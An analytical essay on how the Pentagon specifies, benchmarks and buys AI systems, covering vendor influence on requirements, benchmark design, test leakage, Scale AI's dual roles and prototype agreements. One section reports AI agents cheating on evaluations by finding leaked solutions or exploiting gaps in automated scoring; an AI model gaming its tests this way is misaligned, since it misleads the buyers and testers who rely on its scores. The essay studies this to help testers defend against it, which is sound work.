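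Officials should also modify requirements "in appropriate cases" so that commercial products can meet them. Fitting a requirement to what is on the market is therefore lawful, and a reviewer can't treat every such change as capture. The reviewer needs to find out whether the command gave up something it needed, and whether it knew it was doing so.

### The mission

The command should describe the result it needs, such as analysts reporting vehicles before they drive out of view. If it asks for "AI-enabled object detection at 30 frames per second", it has already chosen a kind of product, and possibly a particular one.

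Vendors mostly influence this step through white papers, short documents in which a company describes a problem and how its technology might help. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), written by lawyers who advise defense companies, recommends that companies start early by following how the Pentagon draws up its new list of operational problems, looking for chances to give input, and matching products to the problems likely to appear on it. It also warns companies to watch for conflicts of interest.

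Officials can benefit when companies follow this advice. For example, a company might point out that software can compare today's video with yesterday's and flag only the vehicles that have moved, a capability nobody in the command had thought to request. But a company that has matched its product to a problem also gains if officials word the problem to suit the product. To check for this, the drafters can delete the technology from the mission statement and ask an analyst whether the statement still describes the job.

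### The operating conditions

The program office can find out which conditions cause trouble by publishing a request for information (a notice with questions for industry) or holding an industry day, where officials brief interested companies together. Both are fairer than private meetings because every company gets the same questions and briefing. Either way, the office can ask each company for its list of known failures and ask how it found them.

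The drafters then have to state how common each condition is, or set a separate requirement for each one. Suppose the Air Force requires the software to find 90 percent of vehicles, and a detector finds 96 percent in clear conditions and 70 percent in rain or under camouflage. If 90 percent of the test vehicles appear in clear conditions and 10 percent in degraded ones, the detector finds 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4 percent and passes. If the test has half of each, the same detector finds 83 percent and fails.

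This detector passes if degraded conditions make up no more than about 23 percent of the test, so a drafter who writes 20 percent instead of 25 decides the result, perhaps without realizing it. The choice can also change which product looks best. Suppose a rival's detector finds 92 percent of vehicles in clear conditions and 89 percent in degraded ones.

| Share of vehicles in rain or under camouflage | First detector | Rival's detector |
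|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.4%, passes | 91.7%, passes |
| 25% | 89.5%, fails | 91.3%, passes |
| 50% | 83.0%, fails | 90.5%, passes |

The command can estimate a realistic mix from its flight records, but the enemy can change it. Once drivers learn that drones are finding vehicles in the open, more of them will use camouflage, so the share of camouflaged vehicles will probably be higher next year than it was last year. A separate minimum for degraded conditions avoids the need to forecast the mix.

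But separate minimums make testing more expensive. With 100 degraded vehicles in the test, a result of 70 percent is accurate only to within about nine percentage points, and getting within four takes about 500 vehicles. Too many minimums can also exclude good products by chance. If a satisfactory product has a 5 percent chance of failing each of ten independent minimums, it has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. The drafters should probably reserve separate minimums for the few conditions that are essential to the command.

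### The cost of each kind of error

In the earlier example of the trade-off between missed vehicles and false alarms, the detector found 85 percent of vehicles with ten false alarms an hour at one setting, and 93 percent with forty at a second. If 50 vehicles pass in an hour, the second setting finds four more of them and raises 30 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a vehicle is at least 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm. On a road with ten vehicles an hour, it finds an average of only 0.8 more vehicles for the same 30 extra false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 37.5 times as bad.

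The command therefore has to tell the engineers roughly how many false alarms it would accept to find one more vehicle, and how busy the roads are. Without those figures, the engineers may adopt the balance between false alarms and missed vehicles that a vendor chose for its demonstration.

Demonstrations are still useful at this step. The program office can invite several companies, have each run its software at several settings on video the office has picked, and keep the results. The office learns very little about the trade-off from a demonstration at only one setting, even if the result is impressive.

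### Measures and thresholds

The 90 percent requirement in the example should come from the mission. Suppose the command wants its analysts to report at least 80 of every 100 vehicles, and trials show the analysts act on nine out of ten correct marks. If they rely entirely on the marks, the software has to mark about 89 of the 100 vehicles (80 divided by 0.9), which the drafters might round up to 90. Anyone who later wants to change the threshold has to dispute the command's goal or the trial results.

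The drafters may find that no product on the market can reach 90 percent in rain. The *FAR Overhaul* text lets them set some performance levels as targets instead of fixed minimums. They could keep rain in the specification by requiring 70 percent at first delivery, naming 90 percent as the target, and giving credit to bidders that come closer to it.

A vendor's influence is easiest to see when the drafters describe the product by its brand name. Officials may not require a brand, product or feature that only one manufacturer offers unless it is essential and market research shows that other companies' products can't meet the need, even with modifications. They must also justify the restriction in writing and, for purchases above $25,000, post the justification.

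The codified *Part 11* still has a section on "brand name or equal" descriptions, in which the buyer names a product and accepts equivalents. The overhauled text, which the FAR Council released in June 2025 according to *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025), has no such section. These descriptions would work poorly for AI anyway, because two detectors that score the same on clear video can score 19 points apart in the rain.

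### The evidence

A specification should also list what a company must submit to support its figures. For the vehicle finder, this might be the results for each listed condition, the number of vehicles behind each result, the setting, and the software version. Government testers will still need their own test data, but this information shows them which conditions the company has barely tested.

Vendors usually contribute to this step by commenting on a draft solicitation. A vendor might object that labelled video of camouflaged trucks is scarce and propose simulated video instead. The program office could reasonably accept simulated video for early screening but require real video before relying on the result.

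Sales to other customers can count as evidence too. The head of an agency may require companies to show that their product has achieved commercial market acceptance, provided the criteria reflect the agency's minimum need and officials consider the whole relevant market. This makes sense for office software, but an Air Force buyer who needs a detector for trucks under camouflage nets would learn little from its sales to companies that count cars in parking lots. The requirement could also shut out a new company whose detector finds those trucks better.

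### Four ways a specification drifts toward a product

Even drafters who follow these steps can end up describing one company's product. The drafting record, which includes successive drafts, meeting notes, emails and companies' slides, usually shows this better than the finished specification. Each sign of this can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer who finds one should ask the drafters and the command about it.

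A drafter may drop a hard condition, as when the Air Force deleted the requirement that its small bomb hit moving targets, in a case GAO decided in 2005. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare versions and look for a condition that appears in the mission statement or an early draft and later disappears without an explanation from the command, particularly if a company had just reported poor results under that condition. The command may have had a good reason, such as cost or a change of mission, but it should be able to produce a signed note giving it.

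Replacing a worst case with an average is harder to spot because the number can stay the same. An early draft might require the software to find 90 percent of vehicles "in each listed condition", and a later one 90 percent "across the test set". The change looks like a wording edit, but it lets the first detector, which would have failed in rain, pass if most of the test is in clear weather. An average may be the right choice if the command cares only about the total number of vehicles found and knows the mix of conditions. The reviewer should look for words such as "overall" or "representative" added without a calculation of that mix.

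Drafters may also set the threshold at whatever a demonstration achieved. Suppose the first detector's vendor demonstrates it on mostly clear video, where it scores 93.4 percent, and the drafters set the threshold at 93. The rival scores 91.7 percent on the same video and fails, although the mission needs only 90 and the rival finds far more vehicles in the rain. A poor demonstration can leave the command with a threshold that is too low. A threshold was probably set this way if it first appears in the record after a demonstration, matches a figure on a company's slide and has no mission calculation to support it.

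This too has an innocent explanation, since Air Force sponsors have to attest that what they ask for is feasible, and a demonstration is the obvious proof. But a system that works on one day's video may not work in a test under other conditions. GAO has found that weapon programs regularly start from optimistic assumptions about test performance. The drafters can avoid confusing what the mission needs with what products have achieved by recording the two separately, with a date and a source for each.

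Finally, the drafters may choose a measure that applies to only one design. Suppose one product gives each vehicle an identity number and keeps that number when the vehicle passes behind a building. Its vendor calls this "track continuity" and reports a score of 95 percent. If the specification requires 95 percent track continuity, a product that only marks vehicles can't comply, even though the specification doesn't name a brand. The requirement is reasonable if analysts have to follow particular vehicles, but not if they only have to find them.

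In that case, the reviewer may find that the definition closely follows one company's white paper, or that only one response to the request for information gave a figure. The program office can ask the other companies whether they could calculate the measure from their own output. If they can't, the brand-name rule arguably applies, because it also covers product features.

All these signs depend on somebody keeping a record. The American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAR Council proposed replacing the requirement for lengthy written acquisition plans with a one-page guide and allowing oral planning where appropriate. The proposal would also move the rules on market research into those on planning. The changes would save time on small purchases such as the vehicle finder, but a program office would still be wise to keep a short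 log of who proposed each criterion and why.

### The requirements process since 2025

Drafters now work under a process that favors existing products and earlier contact with companies. It replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). In a November 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said JCIDS often took more than 300 days to validate a document and had a 400-page manual. He complained that requiring so many reviewers to agree produced "over-specified requirements that satisfy everyone and serve no one", while other requirements were so vague that companies couldn't tell when they had finished.

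Both complaints are relevant to AI. A specification can require an unnecessary frame rate and still leave "representative video" undefined. GAO's figures also support the general concern about speed. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years in 2019. Approving requirements accounts for only part of that time.

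Under the new process, the joint council ranks the military's main operational problems each year. A new organization, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, presents those problems to companies, runs experiments with their products and uses its analysis to refine requirements. Officials can then use a special reserve to pay for the solutions that work. In the memo that set this up, the Department of Defense also told the services to engage industry earlier, accommodate "buy-before-build" approaches, and give purchasing officials more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost.

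Such experiments could produce better evidence than vendors' demonstrations, because the government organizes them and can choose the conditions. But they also show officials products before the requirement is final, which makes it easier to set a threshold at whatever a product achieved. The memo requires the experiments to comply with procurement and ethics law, which addresses improper favors but doesn't prevent an honest engineer from copying a product's result into the requirement.

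The preference for commercial products became stronger at the same time. According to Carahsoft's *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025), a summary by a company that sells technology to the government, officials must look first for a commercial product, then for an existing one they can modify, and develop something new only if both searches fail.

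In the annual defense act, Congress also ended joint validation of the services' requirements, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*. It created positions for executives who manage groups of related programs and prioritize commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition* explains that the act also extended the commercial preference to prime contractors and subcontractors. The preference could therefore affect the choice of a vehicle finder that comes as part of a drone.

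Contracting officers now have to justify non-commercial purchases with specific market research, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*. This gives more weight to what vendors say about their products. If the Air Force wants to pay for a new detector that can find camouflaged targets, it first has to show that commercial detectors can't, and much of the available information comes from the companies that sell them. The program office should test a few of these products on its own video before it accepts that they can or can't do the job.

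Most former officials and outside experts who commented welcomed the end of JCIDS, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the joint reviewers "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". If he is right, they probably stopped few requirements that favored a vendor, so ending their reviews removed little protection. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space official, said the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. The exemptions may not explain that success, since leaders may grant them to programs that already have money and strong support. The Council on Foreign Relations published a broader argument for taking more risk in purchasing, partly on the grounds that the old system focused on minor requirements at the expense of important capabilities.

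A senior service official who spoke to Breaking Defense anonymously agreed that the change would save time, but thought the joint review had been important for rigor. The official worried that the Army might buy small drones for the Pacific that couldn't cover the distances there. Without joint review, a service could leave out an operating condition that an outside reviewer would have noticed. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, had criticized JCIDS for months and wrote that abolishing it could be as positively disruptive as the 1986 law that reorganized the military (Greenwalt, 2025). But he shared part of the official's concern, telling Breaking Defense it was unclear how the new experiments would take account of what commanders in the field needed.

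The replacement process partly addresses this problem. According to MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing on the new rules, the combatant commands that direct operations can now specify tasks, conditions and standards without a service to sponsor them. A command could include rain and camouflage among the conditions. But the option is for gaps that pose an unacceptable operational risk, and a vehicle finder's poor performance in rain might not qualify.

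Testers could also notice a missing condition if they saw the draft early enough. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the department's test policies, including one to involve testers in planning purchases. The department fully agreed with seven. In November 2025, Hegseth had ordered less oversight of testing and simpler test requirements as part of the wider reform.

Critics also worry about Hegseth's willingness to buy products that fall short of requirements. He argued that "an 85% solution" in troops' hands today was far better than a perfect one that never arrived, and said bids would no longer have to meet every requirement. Evaluators would look at "mission effectiveness, not specification compliance". Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute warned that without an incentive to meet every requirement, companies might deliver faster but produce something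 that "may not do what you want it to do" (Toropin, 2025, *Hegseth outlines new weapons buying priorities in remarks at National War College*).

Judging bids by mission effectiveness could help with drift, because a company gains less from an odd metric if evaluators check whether analysts find more vehicles. But mission effectiveness is harder to measure before a purchase, and evaluators have more room to favor a product they like. If officials no longer reject bids for missing a requirement, minimum performance in rain becomes one consideration among many, and the first detector could win on its results in clear weather.

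That might still be a sensible purchase. An analyst with no software would probably be better off with the first detector now than with a better one in three years, as long as the analyst knows that it misses three vehicles in ten in the rain. The program office can make the analyst more likely to know this by keeping the rain requirement in the specification and recording that the product doesn't yet meet it. If the office deletes the requirement so that the product complies, the vendor has no obligation to fix the problem, and the analyst may discover it only when using the detector in the rain.

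## Building the benchmark

If the program office keeps the rain requirement in its specification, someone still has to build a test that includes rain. For AI models, that test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets officials compare products. The vehicle finder's benchmark would consist of labelled video. A language model is harder to test because two good answers to the same question may have few words in common.

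Suppose the Army wants a language model to list the main findings in each after-action report, in which a unit describes what went right and wrong in an exercise or operation. The people who build the benchmark have to choose the reports, decide what counts as a finding and set a penalty for inventing one. Any of these choices can favor one company's model, though most look like technical details.

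### Why the Pentagon wants its own tests

*Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) explains to defense buyers that testers can use a published set of test questions or write their own. A published set is quick and cheap to use, but vendors can train on it, and it probably covers the wrong tasks.

For *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, searched a large repository of research preprints for benchmarking studies tied to language models. They report that the number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2 percent concerned defense. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. A simple search like this misses classified tests and tests that companies keep private,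 but an officer looking for a public benchmark on after-action reports would probably not find much.

The CSIS researchers want academics, nonprofits, companies and government to build a "Defense Benchmarking Suite" together, and they hope rival benchmarks will compete in a shared repository. The Federation of American Scientists also proposed a repository, but would put the CDAO in charge of it and shift leadership of benchmarking from vendors to the department. It suggests an extra $10 million for this and wants vendors to test their products on the benchmarks before the department awards a contract.

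A wide community would probably catch more bad items than one office could. But if the repository is open, its contents will eventually end up in somebody's training data. The department could publish its methods and some sample items while keeping the scored items secret. Outsiders then couldn't check the scored items, so the department would need reviewers with security clearances and no stake in the outcome.

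### From a user's task to a score

The builders start by collecting tasks from the people who will use the model. A random sample of reports from the Army's archive would be the safest source, because most easier methods reflect somebody's preferences. If the builders instead use requests that soldiers have typed into an existing tool, they will get many tasks the tool does well and few it does badly, since people stop asking for things that don't work. That would favor the tool's vendor, even if the vendor had no part in choosing the tasks. A headquarters can also bias the sample by submitting its tidiest reports.

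Next, the builders split each task into items they can score. Suppose a report contains ten findings, eight stated outright and two implied, which a reader can work out only by connecting remarks on different pages. Model A lists all eight stated findings, while Model B lists six of those and both implied ones, so each scores 80 percent. If the builders drop the implied findings because reviewers can't agree on how to word them, Model A scores 100 percent and Model B scores 75. That reason is defensible, but the benchmark would no longer cover the part of the job for which an officer most needs help.

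Items also have to be hard enough to separate good models from poor ones. One way to find hard items is to test drafts on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong, but this penalizes whichever model the builders used. Suppose Models A and B would each answer 80 percent of ordinary items correctly. If half the benchmark is ordinary items and half is items that Model A failed, Model A scores 40 percent. Model B still scores 80 percent if its mistakes are unrelated to Model A's. Models tend to share some mistakes, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, a company that chose items this way could lower a rival's score without writing an unfair question. Builders can avoid the problem by testing drafts on several models that aren't in the competition.

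The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model lists nine of ten true findings and invents six more, while another lists eight and invents none. A rule that counts only true findings puts the first model ahead, nine to eight. Subtracting a point for each invented finding puts the second ahead, eight to three. The command should set that penalty, as with the vehicle finder's false alarms.

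Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the way the instructions, or "prompt", are written affects a model's behavior and therefore its evaluation, and that settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is, significantly influence the results. A vendor that helps write the test prompts knows which phrasing suits its own model. The testers could let every company submit its own prompt, under the same limits on length and examples, or they could write one plain prompt for everyone.

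A score of 80 percent means little without baselines. The builders can measure how well an officer does without help and how well a freely downloadable "open" model does. An open model is a useful baseline because anyone can rerun it and check the figure. But whoever chooses the baseline can make a product look good by comparing it with an outdated model or with tired novices.

The most useful baseline for a purchase is a comparison of the same officers' work with and without the model, which the CSIS researchers call an "uplift study". An officer working alone might identify eight of ten findings, the model seven, and the two together nine. People and software don't always do better together, though. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Pentagon research program on AI for air combat in which test pilots often took over from the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar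 tactics.

The builders then secure a held-out test set, which contains items no vendor has seen. Testing a language model can expose these items, because many companies offer their models only through an online connection that sends each question to the vendor's computers. The department can make the vendor promise not to keep the questions, but running the model on machines the government controls is safer. Another option is to have a neutral host run the test. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the institute runs tests on unreleased data that outside organizations supply, partly to make sure that no developer has trained on it.

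Some items will leak anyway, so the builders have to write new ones and retire the old. They can check whether a leak has affected the scores by comparing results on old and new items. Suppose a vendor's latest model gets 92 percent on 200 old items and 84 percent on 200 new ones. That gap is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce with sets of this size, but the new items may be harder. To check, the builders can run a copy of an open model that they downloaded before anyone wrote either set. If that copy scores about the same on both, the new items probably aren't harder, and the vendor's model has probably seen the old ones.

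Vendors should be able to report faulty test items, but they shouldn't decide which items to retire. A company will study the items it failed much more closely than those it passed, so even honest complaints would gradually remove the items that count against it.

### Scale AI as test writer and supplier

In February 2024, the CDAO gave much of this work to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* describes a one-year contract to create a way to test language models for military use. One intended use was organizing the findings of after-action reports.

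Scale planned to build held-out datasets with people inside the department, who would write questions and reference answers. Several layers of reviewers would then check that each answer was as good as expected from someone in the military. Scale would run existing language models on the finished datasets and write "model cards", short documents on where each model works well. The partners wanted to automate as much as possible so that officials could quickly get a rough idea of how a new model would perform.

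This was a reasonable plan because it combined the military insiders' knowledge, which Scale lacked, with Scale's experience with language models, which few officials had in early 2024. The department could also have turned to other firms, since JAIC, the CDAO's predecessor, had signed purchase agreements with 79 vendors for AI testing services.

Scale also had commercial ties to the companies whose models it would test. In its announcement of the contract, Scale named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic among the organizations that trusted it, and mentioned years of partnership with "every major model builder". It also planned to integrate the military benchmarks into its own testing platform. If the benchmarks run only there, the department has to keep buying access or pay someone to move them.

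The department has since become a much larger customer for Scale's other products. In September 2025 the CDAO signed a five-year agreement for Scale's AI tools (Collins, 2025). The tools include Donovan, a platform on which analysts use AI agents to search and summarize large amounts of text. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (May 2026), Kathryn Harris, Scale's head of defense, announced a fivefold increase in the agreement's ceiling.

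| Date | Agreement | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | One-year CDAO contract for benchmarks and a test framework for language models | Not given |
| August 2025 | Army contract for AI research and development services | $99.5 million |
| September 2025 | Five-year CDAO agreement for Scale's AI tools, including Donovan | Up to $100 million |
| May 2026 | Expansion of the September 2025 agreement | Up to $500 million |

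The larger figures are ceilings rather than sales, but Harris says demand exceeded the original ceiling, and that any part of the department can order any Scale product under the agreement without a new competition. One of those products, the Scale GenAI Platform, lets government staff adapt, test, evaluate and deploy AI models on classified networks. A military office could therefore order Donovan and use the GenAI Platform to judge how well it works.

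That would be a clear case of impaired objectivity. No public source appears to show that it has happened, or that Scale has biased any test in favor of its own products or its customers'. The company's announcements and the trade press reports don't describe any conflict safeguards, such as separation between the staff who write tests and those who sell Donovan, or a rule that someone else must test Scale's products. The agreements may contain such terms, but the government seldom publishes the full text.

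Outsiders also now find it harder to learn who supervises these agreements. This fall the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office said its existing programs and partnerships would continue. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the office's best-known program, the Maven Smart System.

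A military office that wants to use the Scale benchmarks can still protect itself fairly cheaply. It can ask whether the government owns the items and the scoring code, and whether another laboratory can run them without Scale's platform. If the office is considering Donovan, its own staff can write a few hundred new items and score them elsewhere.

### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, asked companies for a general system for testing AI. They called the project MYSTIC DEPOT and used a solicitation process that leads to a prototype agreement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* explains that they wanted a set of government benchmarks and a "harness", the software that feeds the benchmark tasks to a model, runs it under controlled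 conditions and records the scores.

The agencies want to use the harness across many programs to assess any AI system "against government-defined criteria". It has to work on secret networks and on computers with no outside connection, simulate poor communications, and launch automated attacks on the models. It should also let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. For the benchmarks, companies had to explain how they would gather requirements from users, break tasks into parts, write scoring criteria, set baselines, validate the result and keep it up to date. They also had to provide "gaming resistance".

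Several of these demands address the ways of tilting a benchmark described above. The builders must set fair baselines with open models and show that the benchmarks can distinguish levels of performance, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Michael Peck of Defense News reported that the evaluation system must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The harness must also run without an outside connection, so testers could use it to keep questions away from a vendor's servers if the vendor agrees to install its model in that offline environment.

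Companies had until March 24 to respond. As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have announced which companies they chose. Press accounts of the solicitation don't mention any rule on whether a company that writes the benchmarks may also sell models the government tests with them.

The fairness requirement doesn't settle that question, because it applies to the finished system, not the company that builds it. A model developer could promise a vendor-neutral benchmark, believe it had delivered one, and still have favored tasks it had trained its own model on. The agencies could exclude model developers, but they would lose some of the people who know most about how models cheat on tests. They could also hire several benchmark writers and keep each one's items out of any competition that the writer or its affiliates enter.

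The harness can favor a product even if the benchmark is sound. If its builder sets a 30-second limit on each answer, a slow model may fail on tasks it could have done in a minute. Simulated network failures will lower the score of a model that runs in a distant data center and hardly affect one that runs on a laptop. Including them is fair if the unit will have a bad connection, but misleading if the analysts work in a headquarters with a good one. The command that will use the product should therefore approve these settings along with the tasks.

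### When models train on the test

A model that has seen test items during training can repeat the answers. Suppose a model would get 80 percent of unfamiliar items right and all of those it has seen. If a quarter of the benchmark has leaked into its training data, it scores 85 percent (three quarters at 80 percent and one quarter at 100). An Army office with a pass mark of 85 would accept it, but soldiers would get a model that is right on only 80 percent of unfamiliar items. The vendor may not know about the leak, because companies collect so much training data that test items can slip in unnoticed.

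Training on questions that merely resemble the test can also raise scores. The best evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this public website, people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Gains on other tasks were limited.

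A vendor that trains its model on material similar to the benchmark improves the product for a military buyer if the benchmark closely resembles the job. The training does harm when the benchmark covers only part of the work, such as exercises in Texas, and the model improves only at that part.

The department's contracts with the largest AI companies allow some of this training. In July 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A news organization obtained the contract documents by suing the government. Under their section on sharing information, the companies were approved to receive material that could include "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

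The contracts don't show which datasets the companies received, if any, or whether anyone trained on them. A developer needs examples of military work to adapt a model to it. But once a company has a dataset, officials can't use it as a held-out test of that company's models, and a rival without a contract would face questions that the other companies could have practiced on. The two-dataset rule in the department's test manual for systems like the vehicle finder would solve both problems here if every bidder got the first dataset and none got the second.

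The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own technology for the department. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is strongest where a company's forecast determines what the testers look for. Officials can use a forecast, like a list of known failures, to add tests, but they shouldn't use it to drop them.

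### When models exploit the grader

A model can also get a high score by satisfying the scoring software without doing the task. Suppose the software checks whether a summary of a report contains each of ten findings. A model that copies the whole report will pass all ten checks, although its answer is useless to an officer who wanted a summary.

This problem grows when models work as agents, using tools over many steps for work like repairing software. CAISI, the civilian center that tests advanced AI models, searched the records of its past agent tests for cheating. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported two kinds. Some models found information that gave away the solution, for example on the internet. Others exploited gaps in the automated scoring, producing work that earned a high mark but defeated the purpose of the task.

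On two well-known benchmarks, one for cybersecurity and one for programming, models solved the task by cheating in roughly 0.3 percent of the records. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, the figure was 4.8 percent. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases, and more capable models may find more loopholes. Cheating at the lower rate would hardly affect a purchase. But a rate of 4.8 percent would raise a model's score from a true 85 percent to almost 90, which would mislead a buyer comparing it with a model that had not found the loophole.

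A model can cheat on a test without anyone at the vendor intending it. Developers train models to succeed at tasks that software scores automatically, so a model may learn to prioritize satisfying the software. Hamin and Edelman recommend that testers close loopholes, state clear rules in the instructions, and read the records of what a model did. Testers can use AI tools to help search those records. Hamin and Edelman also want each benchmark to have standard rules on which tools a model may use. A military office could use the contract to require the full record of every test run, because it can't detect this kind of cheating from the scores.

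### When vendors report their best run

A vendor can get a misleading score by trying often enough, even without leaks or loopholes. Suppose it has ten variants of a model for after-action reports, and each would get 85 percent of all possible items right. The benchmark has 200 items and the pass mark is 88 percent. The 200 items are a sample, so each variant's score depends partly on luck. The standard error, the typical error from sampling, is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points.

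A single variant has about a 14 percent chance of reaching 88 percent, but with ten independent scores, the chance that at least one passes is about 77 percent. The best of the ten is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 89 percent. The vendor can then truthfully report a passing score, and the Army gets a model that is no better than the other nine and doesn't meet the requirement.

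Variants of one model would probably share many mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten averages about 87.7 percent, and at least one passes roughly half the time, which is still far above 14 percent.

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from Chatbot Arena, and found that the site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the score they liked. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

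The researchers couldn't see the scores of those private variants, so they couldn't measure how much Meta or Google gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. That difference is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, so a company could have moved past those four models by luck and kept the better result. When the researchers submitted two different variants of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

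Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper. Their simulations are less convincing than their experiment with identical copies, because the paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The experiment doesn't depend on the simulations, and the statistics behind it apply to any benchmark with a limited number of items.

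Model developers normally choose the best of several variants, which is fine when a vendor uses its own data but a problem when it can use the government's test. This could easily happen in a military purchase. A program office might let bidders try the benchmark before the competition so that they can fix technical problems. Or it might automatically score every new version, as the agencies want the MYSTIC DEPOT harness to do. A vendor that releases a version every month would then get twelve attempts a year on the same items.

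The most direct remedy is a larger test. This table shows how the same ten variants, each with a true accuracy of 85 percent and independent errors, would do against the 88 percent pass mark.

| Items in the test | Standard error | Average best score of ten | Chance that one variant passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 points | 89% | 14% | 77% |
| 800 | 1.3 points | 87% | 1% | 8% |
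| 2,000 | 0.8 points | 86% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

A larger test is also fairer to good products. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent has about a 15 percent chance of failing the 200-item test through bad luck, and almost no chance of failing the 2,000-item test. But if an expert needs half an hour to write and check each item, 2,000 items take 1,000 hours, and experts with the right clearance are scarce.

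Registering submissions costs much less. Before the test, each vendor names the exact version it is offering. Its affiliates can't enter copies, and the office records every run. Singh and colleagues recommended similar rules for Chatbot Arena. They proposed that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. With one registered submission, the chance that an 85 percent model passes the 200-item test drops from 77 to 14 percent. Lowering it further would take more items, because a single submission can still pass by chance.

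The office can also keep a fresh held-out set for retesting each vendor's best variant. If that variant scores 89 percent on the first 200 items, testers run it once on 200 new ones. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the variant's expected score is 85 percent, and it has only a 14 percent chance of passing again. Even a vendor with ten tries at the first test has only about an 11 percent chance of passing both. The fresh set works only once for each vendor, because a company that fails and returns with a new variant is choosing among attempts again.

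A small program that can afford only 400 items should therefore use 200 to compare the bidders and keep 200 to test the system it wants to buy. It should also tell bidders about the second test in advance, so that vendors have a reason to submit the variant they believe is best rather than one that scored well by chance.

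## Prototype agreements, where fewer rules apply

The Air Force may never hold an ordinary competition for its vehicle finder, because it can sign a prototype agreement instead. The law calls this an "other transaction" because it is not a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Most purchasing law doesn't apply to it. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made these agreements the default for programs on the Pentagon's software pathway.

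A company that successfully completes its prototype can receive a production contract without a new competition, and it helps negotiate the criteria for success. A few lines in a small agreement can therefore determine a much larger purchase, and rivals have few chances to object to them.

### From a problem statement to production

The Defense Innovation Unit and other offices can start with a commercial solutions opening, a call for proposals that describes a problem and leaves the solution to companies. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) gives officials wide freedom over the steps that follow, though the usual ones are simple.

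The office publishes a short problem statement, for example that analysts can't watch all the video their drones collect. Companies answer with a few pages, a recorded demonstration or a live pitch, and the office asks the most promising ones for full proposals. It then negotiates the work, the price, the data rights and the conditions for success with one or more of them. Normally, at least one "nontraditional" defense contractor, a category that includes Microsoft, has to play a significant part. Agreements can also qualify in other ways, such as when someone other than the government pays a third of the cost.

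The company builds and demonstrates the prototype, and the two sides can change the terms as they learn. If an official determines in writing that the prototype succeeded, the office can award a production contract. Other parts of the department can also award production contracts based on the same prototype.

A problem statement protects against one kind of capture, because it doesn't require a frame rate or feature that only one product has. The guide tells officials not to prescribe an approach. But someone still has to write measurable criteria. In an ordinary purchase, the office normally publishes them before companies bid, so rivals can object. With a prototype agreement, the office may settle the criteria after the pitches, in private talks with a company it has already chosen.

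### How much military AI the department buys this way

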